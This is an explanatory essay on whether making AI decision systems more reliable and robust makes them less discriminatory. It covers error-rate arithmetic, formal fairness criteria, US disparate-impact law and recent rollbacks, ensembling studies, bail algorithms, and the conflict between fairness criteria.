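# Do reliability and robustness make AI systems less discriminatory?

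## What reliability, robustness and discriminatory outcomes mean

Banks, employers, hospitals, welfare offices and police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort people. Such a system takes in data about a person, such as a loan application or a photograph, and produces a decision or score that someone then acts on. Engineers study whether the system works consistently (reliability) and keeps working when conditions change (robustness). Civil rights lawyers and algorithmic fairness researchers study whether it treats groups of people differently. Standards for trustworthy AI often list the two concerns together, so readers can easily assume that progress on one brings progress on the other.

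One such standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is now revising it. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, with "Valid and reliable" and "Fair, with harmful bias managed" as separate entries. Being valid and reliable is necessary for trustworthiness but need not be sufficient, and NIST gives "highly secure but unfair systems" as an example of what to avoid.

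### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Accuracy is the closeness of a system's results to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true", a wording that NIST takes from an international standard. The word "accepted" matters because developers score a system against records, and the recorded quantity that they train it to predict (its target) may differ from what its users care about.

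Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. A face-matching gate at an airport is reliable if it handles the same traveler the same way in March and in November, with the camera and lighting its makers planned for. A consistent system can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy. Whether a system is reliable also depends heavily on what its operator requires, and requiring a low average error rate is different from requiring a low error rate in every group.

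Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The circumstances come in several kinds:

- *Noise* is accidental degradation of the input, such as a blurred photograph, a bad phone line or a typing error.
- *Deliberate attack* covers inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake (adversarial examples) and tampering with the training data (data poisoning). NIST files these under security and resilience, but machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to them as robustness too.
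- *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a system and the data it meets in use. A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's patients has this problem from the first day.

The definition does not require performance to be equal across groups. A system that makes many mistakes about one group in good light, and as many in bad light, has maintained its level of performance. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so a developer may not be able to improve both at once.

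### Counting errors

Many of these systems make a yes-or-no decision about whether to flag a person. The flag might mark a suspected fraud, a match to a wanted person's face or a patient who needs extra care. Comparing each decision with the truth gives four possible outcomes.

| | The system should flag the person | The system should not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| **It does flag them** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
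| **It does not flag them** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Each error rate comes from dividing within a column, because the column contains everyone to whom that mistake could have happened:

- True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people the system should flag that it does flag.
- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of those people that it misses. The two rates add up to one.
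- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of people it should not flag that it flags anyway.

Accuracy is the share of all people the system classifies correctly, or (TP + TN) divided by the total. When the thing to detect is rare, a system can have high accuracy without detecting it. If one person in a hundred is a fraudster, a system that never flags anybody is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

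"Positive" here means only that the system flagged someone. A flag that starts a fraud investigation harms the false positives, whereas one that brings extra medical care leaves the false negatives without it. Often the system gives each person a score and flags those above a threshold that its operator chooses. With the same scores, a higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives.

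In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people whom a system should not flag, 9,000 belong to a majority group and 1,000 to a minority. The system wrongly flags 0.5% of the majority and 10% of the minority.

| Group | People | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Minority | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 145 | 1.45% |

The system is right about 9,855 of the 10,000 people, an accuracy of 98.55%. The minority makes up a tenth of the population but receives 69% of the wrong flags. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figure would probably be satisfied.

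Two common measures of the difference are the absolute gap and the ratio. The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, here 10% − 0.5% = 9.5 percentage points. The ratio is one rate divided by the other, here 10% / 0.5% = 20, so an innocent member of the minority is 20 times as likely to get a wrong flag. The worst-group error, the error rate of the group for which the system does worst, is 10%.

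The overall rate looks good because the minority's rate counts for only a tenth of the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. The smaller a group is, the less its errors affect the overall rate. Evaluators can see the problem only if they report results for each group as well as the average, which is called disaggregated evaluation. NIST says that accuracy measurements "may include" this.

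### Four criteria of fairness

Researchers have defined several formal criteria for treating groups equally. In the formulas below, *Y* = 1 means the system should flag the person, *Ŷ* = 1 means it does, *S* is the score, and *a* and *b* are any two groups. P(… | …) is the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second is true.

**Demographic parity** holds when the system flags each group at the same rate, whatever the truth about its members:

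P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *b*)

**Equal opportunity** holds when each group has the same true positive rate:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *b*)

**Equalized odds** adds to equal opportunity the condition that each group has the same false positive rate:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *b*), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

**Calibration** holds when a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group:

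P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *b*), for every score *s*

The system in the example fails equalized odds because its false positive rates differ between the groups (0.5% and 10%). The example doesn't show whether the system satisfies equal opportunity, because it includes nobody the system should flag, or whether it is calibrated, because it doesn't include the underlying scores. An imperfect system generally cannot meet all four criteria at once when groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that truly has the outcome. Anyone who calls a system "fair" therefore needs to say which criterion they mean.

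### Three meanings of "discriminatory outcome"

People who call an AI system discriminatory may mean different things. One is *unequal errors*, where the system is wrong about one group more often than about another, as in the example. NIST attributes this kind of statistical bias largely to samples that do not represent the population, and adds that it can arise without prejudice or intent.

Another discriminatory outcome is *unequal treatment of like cases*, as when two applicants have the same qualifications and record but the system ranks one lower because of race or sex. An auditor can look for this by changing only the detail that reveals the group, such as a first name, and running the application again. Equal error rates do not rule it out. If an operator equalizes two groups' false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold, two people with identical scores could get different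 decisions.

The remaining complaint is about *unequal burdens from a neutral rule*. The system applies the same rule to everybody, possibly without any mistakes, but the rule burdens some groups more than others. One example would be a requirement to apply through a smartphone app. NIST makes a similar point about systems whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

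US law has long-standing names for two of these. Unequal treatment of like cases is called *disparate treatment*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against a person "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Whether an employer has done so depends on its motive.

*Disparate impact* is the legal doctrine that covers neutral rules with unequal burdens. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion sharply critical of the doctrine, the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. But the Supreme Court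 ruled against the company because both requirements disadvantaged Black workers and neither had a significant relation to doing the job well. A machine that checked diplomas with perfect accuracy would have put Black workers at the same disadvantage.

Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has up to three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that is equally effective and has less impact, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

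How well a system works matters most at the employer's step. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a hiring procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which roughly means gathering evidence that it measures something the job requires. So good performance can excuse a disparity in court without removing it.

Unequal errors have no separate legal doctrine. A plaintiff could offer them as evidence under either doctrine, depending on what caused the errors and who was denied a job because of them.

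### The executive order against disparate-impact liability

The federal government now opposes the disparate-impact half of this law. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Donald Trump signed on April 23, 2025, makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies to give such enforcement low priority. It also directs the attorney general to begin repealing the corresponding regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, and to examine whether federal law overrides state versions of the doctrine.

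The order's rationale is that liability for unequal results pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) in support. New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored the others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. A developer who retunes a hiring model because of its results by race could face the same charge. The opposing view comes from *Griggs*, where the Court reasoned that Congress had aimed the statute at the consequences of employment practices as well as motives.

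Agencies have done much to carry out the order. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has issued a similar final rule, discussed in KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

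In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and leaves open whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reported that fair-housing groups and two firms sued over the rule in May. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October.

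The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 employment guidelines are unconstitutional and that Title VII covers only practices with a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. By October, a proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, and that New York has recently written disparate impact expressly into its human rights law. An employer that uses a hiring model can therefore still face a disparate-impact suit, though probably not from the federal government.

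### The question

In these terms, the question is whether raising a system's average reliability or robustness reduces unequal errors, unequal treatment of similar cases or unequal burdens from a neutral rule, and if so, under what conditions.

We can partly answer the question for unequal errors with arithmetic. Suppose that engineers improve the system from the example above in one of three ways.

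| Change | Wrong flags | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 98.55% | 9.5 points | 20 |
| Majority's rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 109 | 98.91% | 9.9 points | 100 |
| Minority's rate falls from 10% to 2% | 65 | 99.35% | 1.5 points | 4 |
| Both rates fall by four fifths | 29 | 99.71% | 1.9 points | 20 |

A rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether the error rates of the majority and the minority have become more equal. Suppose the minority has the higher error rate. If only the majority's rate falls, both the difference between the rates and their ratio grow. If only the minority's rate falls but remains the higher one, both shrink. If the two rates fall by the same proportion, the difference shrinks but the ratio stays the same, so whether the groups have become more equal depends on the measure. In general, while the minority's rate remains higher,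 the difference shrinks only if that rate falls by more percentage points than the majority's, and the ratio shrinks only if it falls by a larger proportion. Similarly, a small average loss of accuracy on noisy inputs can include a large loss for a small group.

Making a system more consistent removes some of the unfairness when two equally qualified applicants get different scores because its outputs vary randomly from run to run. It doesn't help when the system marks one of them down for belonging to a group, since a more consistent system would do that every time.

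Improving reliability helps least when the burden comes from a neutral rule. Fewer mistakes can reduce only the part of the burden that mistakes caused, and in the diploma case there were no mistakes.

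## The case that reliable, robust systems discriminate less

Many discriminatory decisions are also wrong. A system that makes few mistakes, even when conditions change, should therefore discriminate less often. Supporters of this view can cite official texts, arithmetic, experiments on machine-learning models and the record of human judges.

### Reliability in standards and law

NIST's diagram of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI shows "Valid and reliable" as the base for the others, because deploying a system that is inaccurate, unreliable or "poorly generalized to data and settings beyond their training" creates risks of every kind. NIST also expects a robust system not only to perform steadily but to minimize potential harm to people in settings its makers did not expect. On that reading, a system that works badly for one group after a move to a new city is not robust.

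The European Union's AI Act explicitly links robustness to bias. *Recital 75*, part of the preamble explaining the law's purpose, calls technical robustness "a key requirement for high-risk AI systems", a category that includes systems for hiring and credit. According to the recital, failure to protect against errors, faults and unexpected situations could harm fundamental rights, which include non-discrimination, through "erroneous decisions or wrong or biased outputs".

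The AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". For example, if a lender's model wrongly turns down applicants from one district, the lender collects no repayment records there, and the next version of the model has even less to learn from. These duties do not yet apply. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, a regulation approved in June 2026 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside products.

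Reliability and robustness could plausibly reduce discrimination against any group that the training data under-represents. For a face-matching system trained mostly on photographs of young adults, an elderly traveler's face is a kind of distribution shift, so making the system handle unfamiliar inputs better should help that traveler most. Some robust training methods have narrowed the gaps between groups, although others have widened them.

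Neither text makes as strong a claim as the popular version. The recital names weak robustness as one cause of biased outputs, so there may be others. NIST warns that working on the characteristics one at a time "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness". EU lawmakers also treat correcting bias as a separate task. Under their May 2026 agreement on the new regulation, sensitive personal data may be processed to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary.

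### A ceiling on group errors

The simplest argument needs only the weighted average from the hypothetical example of wrong flags. If groups 1, 2 and so on make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … of the population and have error rates *e*₁, *e*₂, …, the overall error rate is

*e* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …

No error rate can be negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. For any group *g*, then, *p*<sub>g</sub>*e*<sub>g</sub> ≤ *e*, and dividing by the group's share gives

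*e*<sub>g</sub> ≤ *e* / *p*<sub>g</sub>

The group reaches this ceiling when it suffers all of the system's errors and everybody else suffers none.

| Overall error | Ceiling for a group that is 50% of the population | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a group that makes up 5% of the population could face an error rate as high as 20%, but if the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, that group's rate can be no more than 2%. The absolute gap between two groups' error rates can't exceed the higher rate, so every gap must approach zero as the overall error does. This requires no fairness technique, and nobody has to know which groups to look for.

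The ratio between two groups' error rates can stay high however small the rates become, because it does not change when both rates fall by the same proportion, as in the earlier example. Face recognition best shows which measure matters in practice, because NIST has tested systems with very low error rates.

The ceiling is also very loose at the error rates of most systems that predict human behavior. If a group's share of the population is no larger than the overall error rate, the ceiling allows any error rate for that group. Models that predict income from census data are wrong about 17% of the time, so a model with that overall accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 15% of the population.

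False positive and false negative rates are even harder to bound, because each is calculated from only part of a group. In a population of a million, a 5% minority has 50,000 members. Suppose 500 of them, or 1%, have a disease that the system should flag. A system with 99.9% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes across the whole population, so it could miss all 500.

Robustness matters here because the ceiling holds only for the population the model was tested on. A hospital that buys a model with a tested error of 0.1% can rely on the 2% ceiling only if the error stays at 0.1% among its own patients.

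### Where a gap in error rates comes from

Most systems are nowhere near zero error, so a stronger argument would have to show that ordinary improvements narrow the gap in error between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) provides one by splitting each group's error into three parts. The split uses a typical prediction, which is the majority vote of many models of the same kind, each trained on a fresh sample of the same size.

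- *Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded information. If two borrowers have identical files and only one repays, no model can get both right.
- *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises where the typical prediction differs from the best possible one.
- *Variance* is the error that arises because individual models scatter around the typical prediction, depending on which sample they happened to learn from.

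Write *N*, *B* and *V* for the three parts, averaged over a group. The expected error of group *a*, and the expected gap Γ between groups 0 and 1, are then

error<sub>a</sub> = *N*<sub>a</sub> + *B*<sub>a</sub> + *V*<sub>a</sub>

Γ = |(*N*₀ − *N*₁) + (*B*₀ − *B*₁) + (*V*₀ − *V*₁)|

The same breakdown applies to overall error, false positive rates and false negative rates. For yes-or-no predictions, the parts are weighted, and scatter in the predictions can lower the error, because a model that differs from the typical prediction may be right when that prediction is wrong.

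| Part | Why it may be larger for one group | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Fewer training examples, or more varied ones | More examples, especially from that group |
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded information predicts the outcome less well | Measuring further variables |

Every remedy in the last column is something an engineer would do anyway to make a model more accurate. Chen and colleagues contrast these remedies with methods that force a model's error rates to be equal across groups. Those methods often make predictions worse for the better-served group, which is hard to defend when the model is predicting a patient's chance of dying.

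In one experiment, researchers used 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained random forests (models that combine many decision trees) without sex as an input. The forests missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Averaged over 50 trials, increasing the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut the gap between these false negative rates by 40%, without any fairness method.

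They also extrapolated the curves and estimated that unlimited records of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates. The forests' false positive rates already differed by about 8 points (11.1% for men, 3.3% for women), so more data would do little to narrow that gap.

The remainder probably comes in part from noise. By one estimate, even the best possible predictor would misclassify 10% to 19% of the men but only 4% to 7% of the women. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can be expected to close the gap unless it gets new information or departs from the best possible predictions. Among executives and managers, the forests missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, possibly because the recorded variables explain men's pay in those jobs better.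 A finer breakdown of managerial jobs might provide useful new information.

An improvement can also widen the gap, because Γ is the size of a sum whose terms can cancel. Suppose noise adds three points to men's error rate and variance adds three points to women's, so that the gap is zero. If more data then removes the variance, women's error rate falls by three points and men's stays the same, which opens a three-point gap. Nobody is worse off, but the better model is less fair if fairness is measured by equal error rates.

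Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that their analysis treats the recorded outcome as the truth and sets aside historical bias in the records. If past discrimination shaped the outcome, as it may well have shaped salaries, a model can reproduce that discrimination exactly even if it has no bias or variance in the statistical sense.

### Arbitrary decisions

Variance is the part of the error that amounts to unreliability. A bank or court normally uses a single model and never sees what an equally good one would have predicted. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 simple models on random resamples of COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records that fairness researchers often use. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, so a court using any one of them would in effect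 get a random prediction for the second person.

Their measure of this is *self-consistency*, the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If *B*₀ of *B* models say no and *B*₁ say yes, it is

SC = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1))

Most of the experiments used 101 models. A person scores 1 when all the models agree and about 0.495 when they split 51–50. With random forests trained on COMPAS, around half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5.

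To remove the arbitrary decisions, Cooper and colleagues took a majority vote of the 101 models and had the system abstain whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75, which happens when more than 14 models disagree with the majority. They called this simple ensembling. In a second version, super ensembling, each of the 101 votes was itself the majority vote of many models, which makes the votes more consistent and abstentions less frequent. They tested both versions on several standard datasets and on mortgage records, including 244,107 from New York.

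| Data and measure | Average single model | Simple ensembling | Super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gap in false negative rates by sex | 6.3 points | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, gap in false negative rates by ethnicity | 0.7 points | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, gap in false positive rates by race | 2.1 points | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Accuracy improved as well. On the census data, the average single forest misclassified about 17% of people. Simple ensembling misclassified about 8% of the people it classified, and would have misclassified nearly 40% of those it declined to classify.

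Cooper and colleagues were surprised to find that, in almost every task, groups' error rates were close to equal when they looked at many models together, even before applying any fairness method. The census data was one of two exceptions. Individual models had very different error rates for the same group, so a researcher who trained only a few could easily find a large gap by chance. An employer could also happen to deploy a model with a large gap, and a vote among many models would protect its applicants. This is probably the best experimental evidence that reliability can remove discrimination without any fairness method.

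The table supports the narrower conclusion that some reported unfairness was an accident of which model the researchers happened to train, not that a steadier system treats groups more equally. The mortgage and COMPAS gaps were already small for the average single model, and voting did not reliably shrink them. In the mortgage data, both groups' error rates fell, but the rate for non-Hispanic applicants fell more, so the gap grew. In the census data, the gap shrank, but men's error rate stayed about 2.2 times women's under all three methods.

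On the census data, Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. Chen and colleagues' forests have much higher rates, 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, and there the rate is higher for women. About 31% of the men in the data and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, and multiplying Chen and colleagues' rates by those shares gives roughly 12% and 5%. Cooper and colleagues' figures therefore seem to be missed high earners as a share of everyone in the group, rather than as a share of its high earners. If so, and if the same is true of the other datasets, small gaps in the table do not establish equal opportunity or equalized odds, because groups with different base rates could match on the table's measure and still differ in the usual false negative rate.

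When a system abstains, somebody still has to decide the case. In the census data, simple ensembling abstained more often for men. Cooper and colleagues consider this arguably better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions, and they rarely saw such imbalances elsewhere. They do not suggest that concern about the fairness of machine learning is misplaced.

More recently, Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025) examined unequal treatment of like cases in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*. For each person in fourteen datasets, they changed protected details such as sex or race, held everything else fixed, and recorded the largest resulting change in the predicted probability. When they sorted people by the size of that change, accuracy fell steadily as the change grew. In eight of the datasets, the protected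 details had no effect on the models' predictions, so the researchers forced the models to use them. The same pattern appeared, though it was weaker where the models predicted poorly to begin with.

The predictions that depend most on a person's group tend to be the least reliable. Antonucci and colleagues suggest using a standard model for the stable cases and a fairness-constrained one for the rest. They note that their result is a correlation, and borderline cases could explain much of it. When the evidence about someone is evenly balanced, a small change can flip the prediction, which is often wrong anyway. The result also covers only how a model treats individuals. A model could ignore race for every applicant and still make more mistakes about one race than another.

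### Consistent algorithms and inconsistent judges

If a court rejects an algorithm, people will decide who goes to jail instead. In a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day. Even a flawed algorithm might discriminate less than these judges do.

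The best-known evidence concerns bail. Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past cases to predict that risk, without giving it race or ethnicity. They then ranked a separate set of defendants by predicted risk and simulated releasing those with the lowest risk first.

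The judges released 73.6% of defendants. The paper's main measure of "crime" was failure to appear in court after release, which happened with 11.3% of all defendants. At the same release rate, the algorithm's choices would have cut that figure by 24.7%. Alternatively, with the algorithm, the city could have kept the figure at 11.3% and jailed 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, a reduction of 42%. The algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. Judges seemed to rank defendants badly, treating "noise" as signal.

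Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges did release. Judges may have had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for jailing the others, so the researchers also tested the extreme assumption that the most lenient fifth of judges never jailed anyone unnecessarily. Under that assumption, the simulated reductions in crime and jailing were still 58% and 44% as large as before.

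The algorithm predicted much better than the judges did but left the racial disparity in jail about the same. Under the judges' decisions, 88.9% of the people in jail belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 90.1% under the algorithm's decisions at the same release rate. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the city could also significantly reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while keeping large gains, but only with a version of the algorithm designed to do so. A smaller jail population would still mean fewer minority defendants in jail, even if their share of it did not change.

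Later work supports the claim that algorithms predict better than people, though not in every case. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which laypeople had predicted as well as an algorithm, and got the same result. On three other datasets, the algorithms predicted better.

Algorithms are also easier to examine than people. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two of his own studies. To measure discrimination in hiring, he and a colleague spent months sending employers fictitious résumés, and found that a white-sounding name brought 50% more callbacks. To find racial bias in a health care algorithm, he and other colleagues only had to run patients' data through it and compare the results, and they soon had a prototype of a fix. This advantage depends on consistency,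 since an auditor learns little from a system whose answers to the same question keep changing, but it also depends on someone doing the audit. Mullainathan wanted careful record-keeping and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise call algorithms a potential force for equity only "with the right safeguards in place". A biased algorithm applied consistently can also harm many more people than a prejudiced hiring manager, who harms the applicants to one firm. The health care algorithm had affected roughly a hundred million people by the time of the study.

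The main objection to the bail result is that the simulation assumed judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged this and called for pilot programs. In practice the scores are advice, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarizes what happened when two states introduced them. In Kentucky, judges disregarded recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities in release grew without an increase in total releases. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts the Virginia study's conclusion that designing an algorithm for less biased scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

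*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a similar result for social class. In an experiment with hypothetical cases, showing judges a risk estimate lowered the probability that they would incarcerate an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%.

Defenders of algorithms can fairly reply that in all three cases the added disparity came from how judges used the scores, which is an argument for making judges follow the scores more closely. The evidence for doing so is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports one trial in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. If judges in Virginia had followed the tool strictly, they would have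 given longer sentences to young people, whom it rated as high risk. Judges spared many of them by departing from it.

If judges followed the tool more closely, it would also matter more that the tool predicts the right thing. The New York algorithm mainly predicted failure to appear, which courts record for every released defendant. Many other tools predict re-arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, a tool can predict re-arrest accurately and look unbiased while overstating that group's risk of offending. If a judge always followed such a tool, the difference in policing would affect every defendant.

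## The case that reliability and fairness are separate properties

Some researchers see the mismatch between re-arrest and offending as one case of a general problem. They argue that better engineering can make a system more consistent, but that consistency does not make it fairer if its errors follow a pattern, or if groups differ in ways that no imperfect tool can even out. The point about errors comes from measurement theory, and the point about group differences comes from arithmetic.

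### Consistent but wrong

Social scientists ask whether a measurement is reliable and whether it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied both questions to computer systems. They call a measurement reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs, including at different times, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. NIST's definition of "reliable" also requires the system to do its job.

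Validity is hard to establish because many systems score things that nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of committing a crime or a teacher's effectiveness. Developers instead use something on record, such as arrests or pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come directly from a mismatch between what a system is meant to measure and what it actually measures.

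Consistency does not repair such errors. Suppose that the bathroom scale from the earlier example reads two kilograms heavy only for people in group B. Each reading is then

reading = true weight + *b* + random error

where *b* is 0 for group A and 2 kilograms for group B. If a person steps on the scale many times and takes the average, the random errors cancel out but *b* remains. A vote among many models works similarly, since it reduces variance but leaves any statistical bias that the models share.

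Greater precision can even make treatment less equal. Suppose a climbing center turns away anyone whose reading is above 80 kilograms. Two people who each weigh 79 kilograms arrive, one from each group. If the random errors follow a bell curve, their chances of rejection are:

| Typical random error (standard deviation) | Person from group A | Person from group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 37% | 63% | 26 points |
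| 1 kg | 16% | 84% | 68 points |
| 0.25 kg | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100 points |

Greater precision narrows the gap between the groups for people a little further below the limit. At 76 kg, a scale with the 3 kg error rejects 9% of people in group A and 25% in group B, while a scale with the 0.25 kg error rejects almost no one in either group. If people's weights were spread evenly around the limit, the two effects would cancel out, and the overall gap between the groups would stay the same however precise the scale became.

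Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would make an estimate of average height more precise, but the estimate would still be too high.

Reliability tests do catch some unfair systems. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a monthly period that started when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers might have found this flaw by checking whether a claimant's calculated income changed with the start date. They also describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

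But steadier ratings would not have made such models fair to teachers. One widely used rating system consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, low-income students and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected existing inequalities than that better teachers avoided those schools.

The distinction also applies to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, treats random errors as reliability problems and systematic errors as validity problems.

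### Why fairness criteria conflict

Now suppose that the records are true and the system has no systematic error of this kind. The groups may still differ in their base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a formula why an imperfect system then generally fails some fairness criterion. Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct. Then

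FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of *n*, *pn* people have the outcome, and the system correctly flags *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

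Suppose that 60% of flags are correct in both groups and that the system misses 30% of the people it should flag in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People with the outcome | 1,500 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 630 |
| Wrong flags | 700 | 420 |
| People without the outcome | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| False positive rate | 700 / 1,500 = 47% | 420 / 2,100 = 20% |

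Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. The developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 20% by flagging fewer of its members. If 60% of the flags were still correct, however, the system would miss 70% of the people it should flag in that group, compared with 30% in the other.

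A more accurate system narrows the absolute gap between the groups' false positive rates but doesn't change their ratio, as long as positive predictive value and the false negative rate remain equal across the groups.

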